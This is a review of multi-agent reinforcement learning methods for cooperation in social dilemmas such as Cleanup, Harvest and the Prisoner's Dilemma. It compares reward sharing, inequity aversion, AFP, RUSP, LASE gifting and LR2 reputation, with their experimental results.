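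*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) sets the stricter standard that cooperation must be best whatever the others do. By that standard, the self-interest level is 3/4 for the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 for its versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt, equivalent to care weights of 1/3 and 1/2. A Stag Hunt in which hunting hare always gives a reward of 3 falls outside the paper's definition of a social dilemma, because hunting stag alone lowers the players' total reward from 6 to 3. No finite care weight would resolve that game by the paper's standard.

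Much of the sharing in larger groups may be unnecessary. In one of their three-player games, each cooperator gives 3 to one particular neighbour and forgoes 1. Each agent can keep only 3/5 of its reward if it must share equally with everyone, but 3/4 if it shares only with the agent whose choice affects it. The care weight towards the affected neighbour is 1/3 in both cases. Agents keep more in the second case because they transfer nothing to an agent whose behaviour would not change.

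Gridworlds have no payoff table from which to calculate the threshold, so in 2025 Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They started with selfish policies, lowered the share of its own reward each agent kept in steps, and looked for the largest share at which collective return was not statistically worse than the best they had measured. With seven learning agents, the estimated threshold was between 0.29 and 0.33 in the Melting Pot version of Harvest, which corresponds to a care weight of about 0.33 to 0.40 on each co-player. In Clean Up it was between 0.25 and 0.29, a care weight of about 0.40 to 0.50. Average collective return in Harvest jumped from 295 when agents kept a third of their reward to 540 at the next lower share. In both games, the average was highest at the estimated threshold rather than with a full team reward, which fits the concern that shared rewards make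 credit assignment harder.

Roesch and colleagues report better collective results in Cleanup and Harvest with α = 100, a care weight of 0.99. Their agents were effectively a team, so the experiment gives little evidence of how small the weight could be and still improve results.

The 2025 estimates are rough because they rest on five seeds and a p-value cut-off of 0.1. In Clean Up, the step at which agents kept 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, so it would have been accepted under the usual cut-off of 0.05, putting the least care weight at 0.40 or lower. The estimates also depend on the agents' earlier training. Agents that had practised alone, and had not yet learned to compete, still learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more than the estimated share, though they took longer.

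Externality Mushrooms turned out not to be a social dilemma. Sharing rewards did not raise collective return there, and when Willis and colleagues mixed cooperative with defecting policies, the group did best with one defector. Eating the mushrooms that reward everyone makes more of them grow, so even a selfish agent benefits in the long run. Selfish agents failed to learn that this was in their own interest when they trained in a full group from the start, but they did learn it when the researchers added players one at a time.

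## Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

A pure altruist benefits from others' rewards no matter how unequally they are distributed. This is one reason McKee and colleagues' altruists could settle into a split where a few agents ate and many worked. Inequity aversion penalizes the agents themselves for such gaps. Hughes and colleagues took this preference from economics and gave it to learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest.

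### The original utility function

People in laboratory experiments will often give up money to make an outcome more equal, yet in other experiments they behave as if they were entirely selfish. The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tried to explain both with one formula. If x_i is the payoff of player i in a group of n, its utility is

U_i = x_i − α/(n − 1) × sum of max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β/(n − 1) × sum of max(x_i − x_j, 0)

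α weights the first sum, which adds up how far the other players are ahead of player i, and β weights the second, which adds up how far player i is ahead of them. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is at least 0 but less than 1. In a two-player game, someone with a β of 0.5 who is ahead doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. At a β of 1 they would throw the dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with an α of 4 who is behind will pay a dollar to cut the other player's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

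In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, inequity aversion makes defecting against a cooperator worth 5 − 5β, so mutual cooperation is stable once β exceeds 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is worth −5α, against 1 for defecting, so no choice of weights makes it worthwhile. With β above 0.4, the dilemma therefore becomes a Stag Hunt, in which a higher α makes cooperating riskier. If β and α are both 0.6, an agent needs to be 80 per cent sure that its partner will cooperate. If α rises to 5, it needs to be 96 per cent sure.

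Larger groups have the same difficulty. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a game in which each dollar a player contributes pays a fixed amount, less than a dollar, to every player. If that amount is 50 cents and the group has five members, two players with a β below 0.5 are enough to stop everyone from contributing. Those two contribute nothing, and the others don't contribute either because they dislike ending up with less than those two.

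If players can pay to punish each other after seeing the contributions, one person may be enough to sustain full cooperation. That person must prefer to contribute when everyone else does, and must so dislike earning less than others that the threat of punishment is credible. With five players and an α of 5, the threat is credible if taking a dollar from someone costs the punisher less than about 21 cents. The experiments Fehr and Schmidt review fit this pattern. Across a dozen studies without punishment, 73 per cent of people contributed nothing in the final round, while in an experiment with punishment, about 80 per cent contributed everything.

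### Running sums of reward

A gridworld has no single payoff to compare, because agents earn rewards at different times. An agent that compared rewards step by step would be ahead only at the moment it ate an apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running sum in which older rewards gradually fade:

e_i(t) = γλ e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast past rewards fade. The modified reward is the agent's own reward at that step, minus the two penalties, computed from the running sums:

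u_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N − 1) × sum of max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × sum of max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0)

Every agent could see every other agent's running sum at each step. After trying a range of weights, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Suppose five agents have running sums of 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0. Each leading agent is 10 ahead of two others, so its penalty for being ahead is 0.05/4 × 20 = 0.25. Each trailing agent is 10 behind three others, so with an α of 5 its penalty for being behind is 5/4 × 30 = 37.5.

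The agent incurs the penalty for being ahead at every step until the gap closes, so even an ahead-weight of 0.05 can add up to a large penalty. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same two games, used a discount factor of 0.99 and running sums that fade by 2.5 per cent a step, so an apple still counts for half its value after 27 steps. With these settings, an agent that is ahead of all four co-players, and stays ahead, gains 1 by eating an apple but incurs later penalties with a discounted value of 1.44. If it is ahead of only two of them, the penalties come to 0.72 and eating the apple is still a net gain. An ahead-weight of 0.05 on running sums can thus have the effect of a β above 1, the range that Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for people.

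### Sharing the work or punishing others

The two weights lead to cooperation in different ways. Aversion to being ahead acts directly on the agent that would otherwise exploit others. In Cleanup, that agent can reduce its penalty by eating less, or by leaving the field to clean the river so more apples grow for the others.

Aversion to being behind acts through the fining beam. In the example above, suppose a trailing agent fines one of the leaders. This lowers its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50, which changes the running sums to 10, 10, −40, −1 and 0. The trailing agent loses 1, but its penalty immediately drops by 8.75, from 37.5 to 28.75. A selfish learner would only lose the 1. If the agent fines those who overeat, overeating stops being profitable even for co-players that don't care about fairness.

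Hughes and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why aversion to being ahead needs many agents, while the other route needs only a few. Suppose that in the short term a defector earns a reward of d and a cooperator earns a smaller reward, c, and that a share p of a large group cooperates. A defector is ahead of the group's average by (d − c)p. Aversion to being ahead subtracts β times that lead from the defector's reward, so defecting is worse than cooperating only when βp is greater than 1. With a β of 1.5, more than two thirds of the group must already be cooperating.

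A cooperator is behind the average by (d − c)(1 − p), and this gap motivates it to impose fines. Suppose fines and envy together reduce a defector's reward by k times this gap more than they reduce a cooperator's. Cooperating then gives the higher reward as long as k(1 − p) > 1. If k = 2, this holds until half the group cooperates, so punishment has its strongest effect when cooperators are rare.

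The argument also implies which route will work in each game. In Cleanup, several agents learn to cooperate early in training, and aversion to being ahead can build on that cooperation. In Harvest, agents first learn to overeat, and punishment can then become effective. But Hughes and colleagues proposed this to explain results they already had, and the part about punishment assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors.

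### What the agents learned

All five agents in each game learned with A3C, a policy-gradient method that also learns a value function. Each agent learned from 24 copies of itself playing in parallel. The baseline used the same algorithm without a consideration term. Hughes and colleagues tested the two aversions separately.

The baseline did badly in both games. Wang and colleagues tested a similar selfish learner with automatically tuned training settings. Its collective return levelled off at about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets by eating the apples as fast as it can.

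In Cleanup, groups of five agents averse to being ahead reached a high collective return. Two of the five consistently did most of the cleaning, so the preference solved the shortage of cleaners without getting everyone to clean. Nearly the whole group had to have the preference, because selfish co-players could exploit agents that had it. Aversion to being behind brought no improvement. A fine may push an agent to try something new, but it doesn't make cleaning more rewarding.

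In Harvest, the results were reversed. Five agents averse to being ahead did only slightly better than the baseline, while making just one of the five averse to being behind greatly improved the collective return and the sustainability of the harvest. Hughes and colleagues explain that who is ahead in Harvest depends on the layout of the apples, which changes quickly, so the penalty for being ahead is a poor guide to whether an agent is overeating. By contrast, an agent can be fined while it is stripping a patch.

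A designer would have to know which kind of dilemma the agents face before choosing the weights. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this by evolving the consideration term. A small neural network turned all five agents' running sums into an extra reward, and they bred the networks that produced the highest returns. When each agent had its own network, selected for that agent's own return, the group did no better than selfish learners in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. When all five agents shared a network selected for the group's return, they did as well as the inequity-averse agents.

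The successful networks also differed between the games. A simple network was enough in Cleanup, and Wang and colleagues interpret it as making agents find others' rewards rewarding. The Harvest network had large weights of opposite sign, which they think may have kept co-players from taking too much. The poor results with individual networks suggest that concern for others doesn't readily evolve when selection depends on each agent's own success.

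Three simpler two-player games show the effects of these preferences without the difficulty of learning to farm. An agent could press a button that gave its own apples to the other player, created extra apples for the other player, or destroyed the other player's apples. Selfish learners never pressed any of the buttons. Agents averse to being ahead gave the other player apples, even their own. Aversion to being behind, which protects the apples in Harvest, here led agents to destroy a richer player's apples even though they gained nothing by it.

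### Delaying the penalty

Inequity aversion may help mainly because it penalizes selfish acts soon after they happen, rather than because of fairness itself. When an agent strips a patch in Harvest, the resulting loss of apples comes much later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple lost 200 steps from now counts for only 0.13 of an apple lost now. In the meantime, the agent and its co-players have done many other things that could have caused the loss, which makes credit assignment hard. A penalty for being ahead arrives within a few steps of the selfish act, and so does a fine from an agent that has just fallen behind. Hughes and colleagues call this an "early warning system".

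To test the idea, they delayed the inequity penalty for being ahead in Cleanup and the one for being behind in Harvest. The benefit disappeared in both cases.

A delayed penalty is discounted slightly more than an immediate one, but it still lowers the return of the policies that incur it. If the agents could reliably find the policy with the highest modified return, delaying the penalty should have made little difference. The result therefore indicates that changing the agents' incentives was not enough, and that they also needed the signal soon after the act that caused it. Devlin and Kudenko's coordination experiment raised the question of whether an added reward term changes what is in an agent's interest or steers what it learns. For inequity aversion, a good part of the effect seems to be on learning.

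The test does not show whether good timing alone would be enough. A late penalty also penalizes whatever the agent is doing when it arrives, which could be cleaning, so delay may have misled the learners as well as depriving them of useful information. A potential-based bonus would have been a useful comparison because it can arrive at the right moment without changing the equilibria.

### Objections

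In Fehr and Schmidt's equilibrium, the threat of punishment sustains cooperation without anyone having to carry it out, but agents that learn by trial and error discover the threat by being fined. Each hit reduces the collective return by 51, the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues found that the group lost a large amount this way in Harvest, so the number of apples eaten rose much more than the collective return did.

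The type of beam also affects what a sustainable harvest means. In some versions of Harvest, a hit removes the target from the game for a while but does not directly reduce its reward. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainability in that version to agents excluding their rivals, which leaves fewer agents collecting apples, and not to voluntary restraint. A count of apples over time cannot distinguish exclusion from restraint.

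Another difficulty is that a running sum counts only past rewards. An agent that has just eaten appears to be ahead of one that has spent the last fifty steps cleaning, even if the cleaner is about to return to a field full of apples. The penalty can then discourage eating just when cleaning has made it possible. Mohamed and colleagues encountered this when they retested inequity aversion in 2026. Agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating altogether in Clean Up, and in Commons Harvest the inequity-averse group finished with a collective return of −1,935.

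Equal rewards are also a questionable goal when agents differ in what they can earn. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If that prisoner defects against a cooperating partner, the defector gets five years and the cooperator three, so the defector is worse off in raw outcomes.

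They then trained ten agents in Harvest, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners received such heavy penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports a similar weakness. Inequity-averse learners improved only marginally when two of the four agents started further from the apples.

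Demir and colleagues' remedy is to rescale each agent's running sum by the lowest and highest values that agent has reached so far, so that agents compare how well each is doing relative to its own past range. With this and two further changes, both types of agent harvested actively and fired at each other less. But because the scale depends on what an agent has already achieved, an agent that others have always kept away from the apples has a low maximum, and it will look well off whenever its sum gets near that maximum.

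Finally, the method requires every agent to know every other agent's rewards at all times. A simulation can easily supply this information, but it is often unavailable elsewhere. Demir and colleagues relax the requirement by letting agents exchange reward estimates with the agents they can see, including what they last heard about the others. This worked about as well as full information, though it still relies on agents reporting their own rewards honestly.

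### Combining altruism and fairness over future returns

Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that their agents respond to past outcomes and make no use of predictions. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* proposes a forward-looking alternative, AFP, that also values others' rewards for their own sake. For two agents, the utility is

u = ( s R_self^ρ + (1 − s) R_other^ρ )^(1/ρ)

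R_self and R_other are the two agents' discounted returns from the current step onward. The share s, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ, at most 1, sets the concern for fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum with a care weight of (1 − s)/s. As ρ falls, unequal returns lose value compared with equal ones, and for very negative ρ only the smaller return counts.

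The Cleanup experiments used s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. That value of s is equivalent to a care weight of 2.33, so without the concern for fairness an agent would value its partner's return more than twice as much as its own. It would then prefer to do all the work and leave all the apples to its partner, because a plain weighted sum gives 7 if the agent gets 0 and its partner 10, but 5 if each gets 5. With ρ at 0.2, the unequal outcome is worth only 1.68, and the agent prefers the equal one. The fairness coefficient counteracts the split into workers and eaters that strong altruism can cause.

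Powers such as 0.2 don't work for negative numbers, so the method applies the formula separately to gains and to losses and subtracts the second result from the first. This reverses the concern for fairness when agents are losing. If both agents lose 5, the utility is −5, but if the partner alone loses 10, the utility is −1.68, so the agent prefers the unequal loss. The problem probably had little effect on the final results, because the agents soon stopped fining each other and their returns became positive.

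AFP replaces the return in a standard policy-gradient method with this utility. The paper describes expected returns, but the algorithm uses the discounted rewards that followed each step in a recorded episode. A cleaner therefore gets credit for the apples it later eats, which a running sum would not yet include. But the agents lose the early warning that Hughes and colleagues considered so important, and AFP agents learned more slowly than the baselines.

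Wang and colleagues had also compared backward-looking terms (running sums) with forward-looking ones, and found that the running sums gave better and more stable results. Their forward-looking agents relied on value functions that were still inaccurate early in training. AFP uses rewards that agents actually received, which may be why forward-looking terms worked better in AFP.

### The AFP experiments

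The main experiment had two learning agents in a harder version of Cleanup where half of all cleaning attempts failed. Each method had ten runs of 50,000 episodes. One baseline was selfish, another gave both agents the average of their rewards, and a third was inequity-averse.

| Learners | Pair's reward per step | Equality of reward | Pair's cleaning actions per step | Evenness of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
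| AFP | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Evenness of cleaning uses the same 0-to-1 scale as equality, with 0 meaning that one agent did all the cleaning. AFP agents cleaned only slightly more than agents that shared the average reward, but collected 72 per cent more. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten AFP runs, in two of the inequity-averse runs and in none of the others. In the normal version of the game, where cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned regularly in six AFP runs and three inequity-averse runs. Ten runs of each are too few to be confident of that difference.

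The comparison with inequity aversion is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers chose AFP's coefficients separately for each game after trying a range of values, but the paper doesn't report the weights used for the inequity-averse agents. Hughes and colleagues found that the right weight depends on the game, so poorly chosen weights could explain much of the gap.

Varying one coefficient at a time gives better evidence of what each contributes. In Cleanup, making agents more altruistic by lowering s from 0.9 towards 0.1 led them to clean more and share the work more evenly, until equality and evenness both collapsed at the lowest values. Strengthening their concern for fairness by lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2, with s kept at 0.3, left the total amount of cleaning about the same but divided both the cleaning and the apples more equally.

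In Harvest, two AFP agents together collected 0.72 apples per step, compared with 0.58 for agents sharing the average reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones. These figures come from a single seed. Harvest is also easy for two agents, since Willis and colleagues found that selfish learners kept up good harvests in groups of up to four.

The researchers trained groups of five in Harvest when they varied ρ, with s fixed at 0.3. Values between 1 and −1 made no noticeable difference. Results improved at −10, but performance still fell during training. There is little inequality to correct in Harvest, because agents that strip the patches together end up equally short of apples. AFP succeeded in Harvest only with pairs, whereas Hughes and colleagues used five agents throughout.

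AFP still assumes that agents know one another's rewards. It also uses whole returns, which adds noise because most of what happens to a co-player may be unrelated to the agent's own actions. The researchers expect this noise to slow learning. All agents in a group had the same coefficients, so the experiments did not test how AFP agents fare with selfish partners. The researchers observe that AFP agents tend not to punish free riders. With s at 0.3, an AFP agent gives a free rider's return the same large weight as a cooperator's.

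## Concern that depends on the co-player

An agent that gives a free rider's return as much weight as a cooperator's is easy to exploit. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose one agent is prosocial, with a care weight of 1, and the other is selfish. Each cell gives the prosocial agent's modified reward first and the selfish agent's own reward second.

| | Selfish agent cooperates | Selfish agent defects |
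|---|---|---|
| Prosocial agent cooperates | 3 + 3 = 6, 3 | 0 + 5 = 5, 5 |
| Prosocial agent defects | 5 + 0 = 5, 0 | 1 + 1 = 2, 1 |

The prosocial agent does better by cooperating in either column, and the selfish agent does better by defecting in either row. They end up in the top right cell, where the prosocial agent's own reward is 0. More training won't change this, because the prosocial agent's modified reward there is 5 and defecting would cut it to 2.

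Repeating the game doesn't help either. Over ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates, the selfish agent earns 50 by always defecting and only 30 by always cooperating. If the partner instead played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the selfish agent's last move, always defecting would earn 14 and always cooperating would still earn 30. Conditional cooperation protects the agent that uses it and gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate.

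The same exploitation occurs in gridworlds. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained one agent to maximise the group's total reward in Cleanup alongside three selfish learners. That agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing, though the group still earned far more than four selfish learners do.

Some earlier methods built the condition into the agent. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) constructed agents that start by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation, and try to return to cooperation afterwards. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) made the agent's behaviour depend only on its own past rewards, so it can respond to a partner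 whose actions it cannot fully see. They also showed that this approach has limits, because outcomes alone don't reveal a partner's intentions.

### Training with random, uncertain preferences

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) tried to get learning agents to discover for themselves how to make their concern depend on the co-player. He argues that agents trained only among cooperators would never have met defection, so nobody could predict how they would respond to it. His method, RUSP, changes how much the agents care about one another from one training episode to the next and leaves them partly unsure how much that is.

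At the start of each episode, the program randomly divides the agents into teams. Five agents might form a team of three and a team of two, or each might be alone. For each agent, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 as the weight on its own reward and another for each teammate's reward, then scales the agent's weights to add up to 1. Rewards outside the team get no weight. An agent that draws 0.2 for itself and 0.6 for its only teammate ends up with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, which is a care weight of 3.

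Each agent sees only its own noisy reading of each of these weights, along with a number for how noisy the reading is. The program draws this noise level separately for each agent and each relationship, up to a maximum called σ_max. One agent may therefore have a clear reading that the two are teammates, while the other's reading is almost uninformative and it has to judge from its partner's behaviour.

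The consideration term exists only in training. During testing, each agent's objective includes only its own reward, and its observations show this without noise. Any cooperation in the test therefore comes from policies the agents learned in training.

Baker first used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2, where an agent with a care weight above 1/2 does better by cooperating in any single round. About three quarters of agents with a teammate draw such a weight, while agents without a teammate are selfish. During training, an agent therefore meets some partners who have good reason to cooperate and some who have no reason to.

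Selfish learners ended up always defecting, while RUSP agents learned to cooperate with each other. They learned this sooner when σ_max was higher. Baker then paired the trained agents with fixed policies that always cooperated or always defected. RUSP agents defected more often against the defector than against the cooperator, which is evidence of direct reciprocity. These results are averages over ten training runs.

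Further tests support the idea that agents need different information to learn to reciprocate. When both agents received the same noisy readings, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up defecting. When their readings differed but were equally unreliable, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with an agent that always defected. Reciprocity also never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and knew it. Reciprocity was much more stable when agents sometimes played against older versions of the policy.

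### Reputation and teams

Indirect reciprocity means treating others according to how they have treated third parties. Baker tested it with three agents, two of which played each round while all three watched. He replaced one agent with a fixed cooperator or defector and kept the agent being tested out of the game until the last round. The tested agent defected more often against the defector than against the cooperator, though it had never played either of them. Selfish learners and RUSP agents trained without uncertainty failed this test.

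In a harder test, an agent built a history with a second RUSP agent, which then played against an agent that always defected. The first agent was then supposed to cooperate with its old partner and defect against the defector. In some runs it cooperated with the partner up to 60 percentage points more often than with the defector, but the results were far from perfect and required a lot of training against past policies.

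To study team formation, Baker used a five-player game called Prisoner's Buddy. In each round, an agent chooses one other agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gets 1. Selfish learners formed no teams and earned nothing, while RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted most of the episode. An agent that leaves its partner for a newcomer gets 3, with 2 from the new pairing and 1 from the abandoned partner. Baker presents this as a temptation to betray a partner, but the agent would also get 3 by staying if the newcomer still chose it, so the temptation is weaker than in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

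In Oasis, a physics simulation, three agents need food to survive, but there is only enough for two. Agents can attack one another, and an agent that dies loses 100 reward and stays out of play for 100 steps. RUSP agents died less often and earned more on average than selfish ones. At the highest uncertainty, however, a single agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had learned to cooperate by keeping it away from the food.

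Baker built in teams, shared rewards, unequal information and networks with memory, but did not reward reciprocity or tell the agents whom to trust at test time. Dividing agents into teams contributed to the result in Prisoner's Buddy, where pairs were less stable if training gave every agent some weight on every other agent's reward. In Cleanup and Harvest, RUSP reached cooperative outcomes with or without uncertainty, so random reward sharing was enough.

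A later experiment suggests that varied co-players may matter more than shared rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by training against both learning agents and a pool of simple fixed policies. An agent trained this way has to work out during the episode whom it is playing. Because it adapts to its co-player, it is vulnerable to extortion, and when two extortionate agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Training against a single other learner did not produce the same result.

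### Gifts to helpful co-players

Kong and colleagues' method, LASE, makes the condition explicit. At each step, an agent gives every co-player a share of the reward it has just received. The share depends on how much that co-player's latest action helped it. If w_ij is the share of agent i's reward that goes to agent j, then agent i learns from

u_i = w_ii r_i + sum over co-players of w_ji r_j

The first part is what agent i keeps and the second is what others give it. Gifts move reward between agents without changing the total. They also reverse the usual direction of concern, because the recipient gains a stake in the giver's reward. If an agent gives away 20 per cent of its reward, a recipient that keeps all of its own acts as though it had a care weight of 0.2 towards the giver.

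To set the share, the agent compares what co-player j did with what it might have done:

w_ij = [Q_i(j's actual action) − expected Q_i over j's possible actions] / [(N − 1)(highest Q_i − lowest Q_i)]

Q_i is agent i's estimate of its own future return, with everyone else's actions held fixed. The expected value weights each of j's possible actions by the probability agent i assigned to it. Dividing by the full range and by the number of co-players keeps the gift to each co-player at or below 1/(N − 1). If the result is negative, the gift is zero.

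Suppose one of four agents in Cleanup expects a return of 10 if a co-player cleans and 4 if it does not, and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that it will clean. The expected value is 5.5. If the co-player cleans, the agent gives it (10 − 5.5)/(3 × 6), or a quarter, of its current reward. If the agent had been certain that the co-player would clean, the gift would be zero, because the rule rewards only help that exceeds expectations.

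In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a LASE agent gives a cooperating co-player a share of its reward equal to one minus the predicted probability of cooperation, and gives a defector nothing. Kong and colleagues used payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability q and predict each other correctly. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns q from the agent's own reward and 1 − q as a gift, for a total of 1. Defecting earns 1.2q, because the agent gives away the rest of its 1.2. The two choices are equal when q is 5/6, whether the co-player cooperates or defects. Above that point, gifts are too small to make cooperation worthwhile. In practice, two trained LASE agents cooperated about 93 per cent of the time.

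In larger games, an agent cannot see everything its co-players see. LASE therefore includes a network that estimates a co-player's view from the agent's own and another that predicts what the co-player will do. Replacing the predictions with equal probabilities for every action only slightly reduced performance, but the agents gave away more. In Cleanup, the average gift weight rose from 0.35 to 0.46.

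### How LASE performed

Kong and colleagues tested groups of LASE learners in four gridworlds, with five seeds each: Cleanup (here with four agents), a Stag Hunt, Coingame and Snowdrift. In Coingame, two agents collect coins, and an agent that takes a coin of the other's colour gains a reward of 1, but the other loses 2. In Snowdrift, when an agent clears a drift, all four agents gain 6 each, but the agent that cleared it loses 4.

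LASE came close to the best possible total in the Stag Hunt (20) and the Snowdrift game (120). In Coingame and Cleanup, it did better than selfish and inequity-averse learners but worse than agents trained on the group's total reward. In a larger Cleanup with eight agents, LASE collected 56.5, compared with 20.8 for inequity-averse learners and almost nothing for selfish ones. In an eight-agent Snowdrift game, it led by only 233 to 228. Both totals were less than half the 528 that clearing all twelve drifts would have earned if the rewards per drift were unchanged.

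In one Cleanup run that the paper examines in detail, a single agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples. Gifts from the other agents narrowed the gap between its reward and theirs. LASE scored 0.80 for equality in Cleanup, while agents maximising the group's total scored 0.50. Selfish learners scored 0.82, but they earned almost no reward.

Two tests with other kinds of co-players address exploitation more directly. In the first, one LASE learner joined three agents with fixed policies in Cleanup. It gave the most to the agent that always cleaned, less to one that acted randomly, and the least to one that always went for apples. Under the formula, an action the learner predicted with certainty earns no gift, so the cleaner received gifts only while the learner's predictions were imperfect.

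In the second test, one LASE agent trained with three selfish learners. The group earned about as much as the group with the lone altruist, but one of the selfish learners did much of the cleaning because the LASE agent's gifts made it worthwhile. This allowed the LASE agent to eat. The result is stronger evidence than cooperation among identical LASE agents, because the selfish learners had no gifting rule.

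### Learning to judge neighbours

Reputation lets agents warn others about a free rider, which they cannot do if each relies on its own experience. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025) placed 400 learning agents on a grid and had each play a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. In each round, an agent either cooperates with all four or defects against all four.

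In their method, LR2, each agent learns two policies. One decides whether to cooperate, given the agent's own reputation and those of its neighbours. The other scores each neighbour after seeing what it did. An agent's reputation, P_i, is a running average of the scores it receives, from 0 for bad to 1 for good. It enters the reward as a multiplier:

u_i = r_i [β + (1 − β) P_i]

At β = 1, reputation has no effect and the agent is selfish. At β = 0.6, an agent with the worst reputation learns from only 60 per cent of its reward. The formula includes no direct concern for others, so an agent takes its neighbours' interests into account only because they judge it.

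The judges learn from their own rewards too. After the agents have adjusted their behaviour to the current reputations, they play again, and each judge updates its scoring policy using the rewards it now gets from its neighbours. Ren and colleagues compare the reward a judge gets from each neighbour with its average across neighbours. Their printed formula sums these differences over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the comparison only makes sense one neighbour at a time. A judge is also penalised for disagreeing with others about the same agent, and a small penalty worked better than none or a large one.

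The agents learned to give defectors average reputations below 0.1, while cooperators averaged about 0.75 even under the strongest temptation in that test. With payoffs of 1.3, 1, 0 and −0.3, LR2 agents cooperated 98 per cent of the time. Agents that could see reputations but whose rewards did not depend on them never cooperated.

The formula shows why cooperators formed clusters. Suppose the payoffs are 1.33, 1, 0 and −0.33, β is 0.6, and cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0. An agent with three cooperating neighbours gets 2.67 by cooperating and 2.39 by defecting. With only two, it gets 1.34 by cooperating and 1.60 by defecting. LR2 thus turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, in which an agent should cooperate only if enough neighbours do. The multiplier also applies to losses, so a cooperator surrounded by defectors gets −1.32 if its reputation is 1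 and −0.79 if it is 0.

A few uncooperative agents can greatly reduce cooperation. With a temptation payoff of 1.30, Ren and colleagues found that cooperation fell from 82 to 35 per cent when a tenth of the agents ignored reputation, and to zero when 30 per cent did. Cooperation also nearly vanished when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four.

The benefit of learning the judgements is less clear. Ren and colleagues also tested fixed rules for assigning reputations. Image scoring marks cooperation as good and defection as bad. Simple standing does the same, except that it doesn't mark an agent as bad for refusing to help one with a bad reputation. Stern judging makes the same exception but also marks helping such an agent as bad. The table shows the share of cooperative actions as the temptation payoff rises.

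| Source of reputations | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned judgements (LR2) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Image scoring | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Simple standing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Stern judging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that LR2 consistently beats the fixed rules, but simple standing beat it at the two highest temptation levels. Image scoring nearly matched LR2 throughout, so the judges may have learned little more than to give defectors lower ratings.

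### What each method needs, and whom it leaves out

None of the three methods shows an agent its co-players' rewards, which is an advantage over inequity aversion. But each needs other information and some mechanism outside the agent.

| Method | What the agent observes | What has to exist outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| RUSP | Co-players' past actions, and noisy readings of who cares about whom | A training program that knows all rewards and mixes them |
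| LASE | Co-players' actions and its own reward | A way to transfer reward |
| LR2 | Neighbours' actions and reputations, and what it earns from each neighbour | Shared reputations, and a rule that scales each agent's reward by its own |

RUSP is the least demanding after training, because its agents only need to observe and remember. LASE and LR2 need their mechanisms for as long as their agents keep learning. LR2 also depends on agents accepting the multiplier, and the agents that undermined cooperation were those that ignored reputation.

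All three can withhold help from an agent that merely fails to cooperate. RUSP agents defect against a constant defector, but every agent in the matrix games is able to cooperate, so we cannot tell from these tests how RUSP agents would treat one that was unable to. In Oasis, the excluded agent may have done nothing wrong, since there was food for only two. In LR2, an agent that defects because it is surrounded by defectors gets the same bad reputation as one that exploits cooperators. Its neighbours cannot defect against it alone, so any that respond by defecting also hurt the cooperators next to them.

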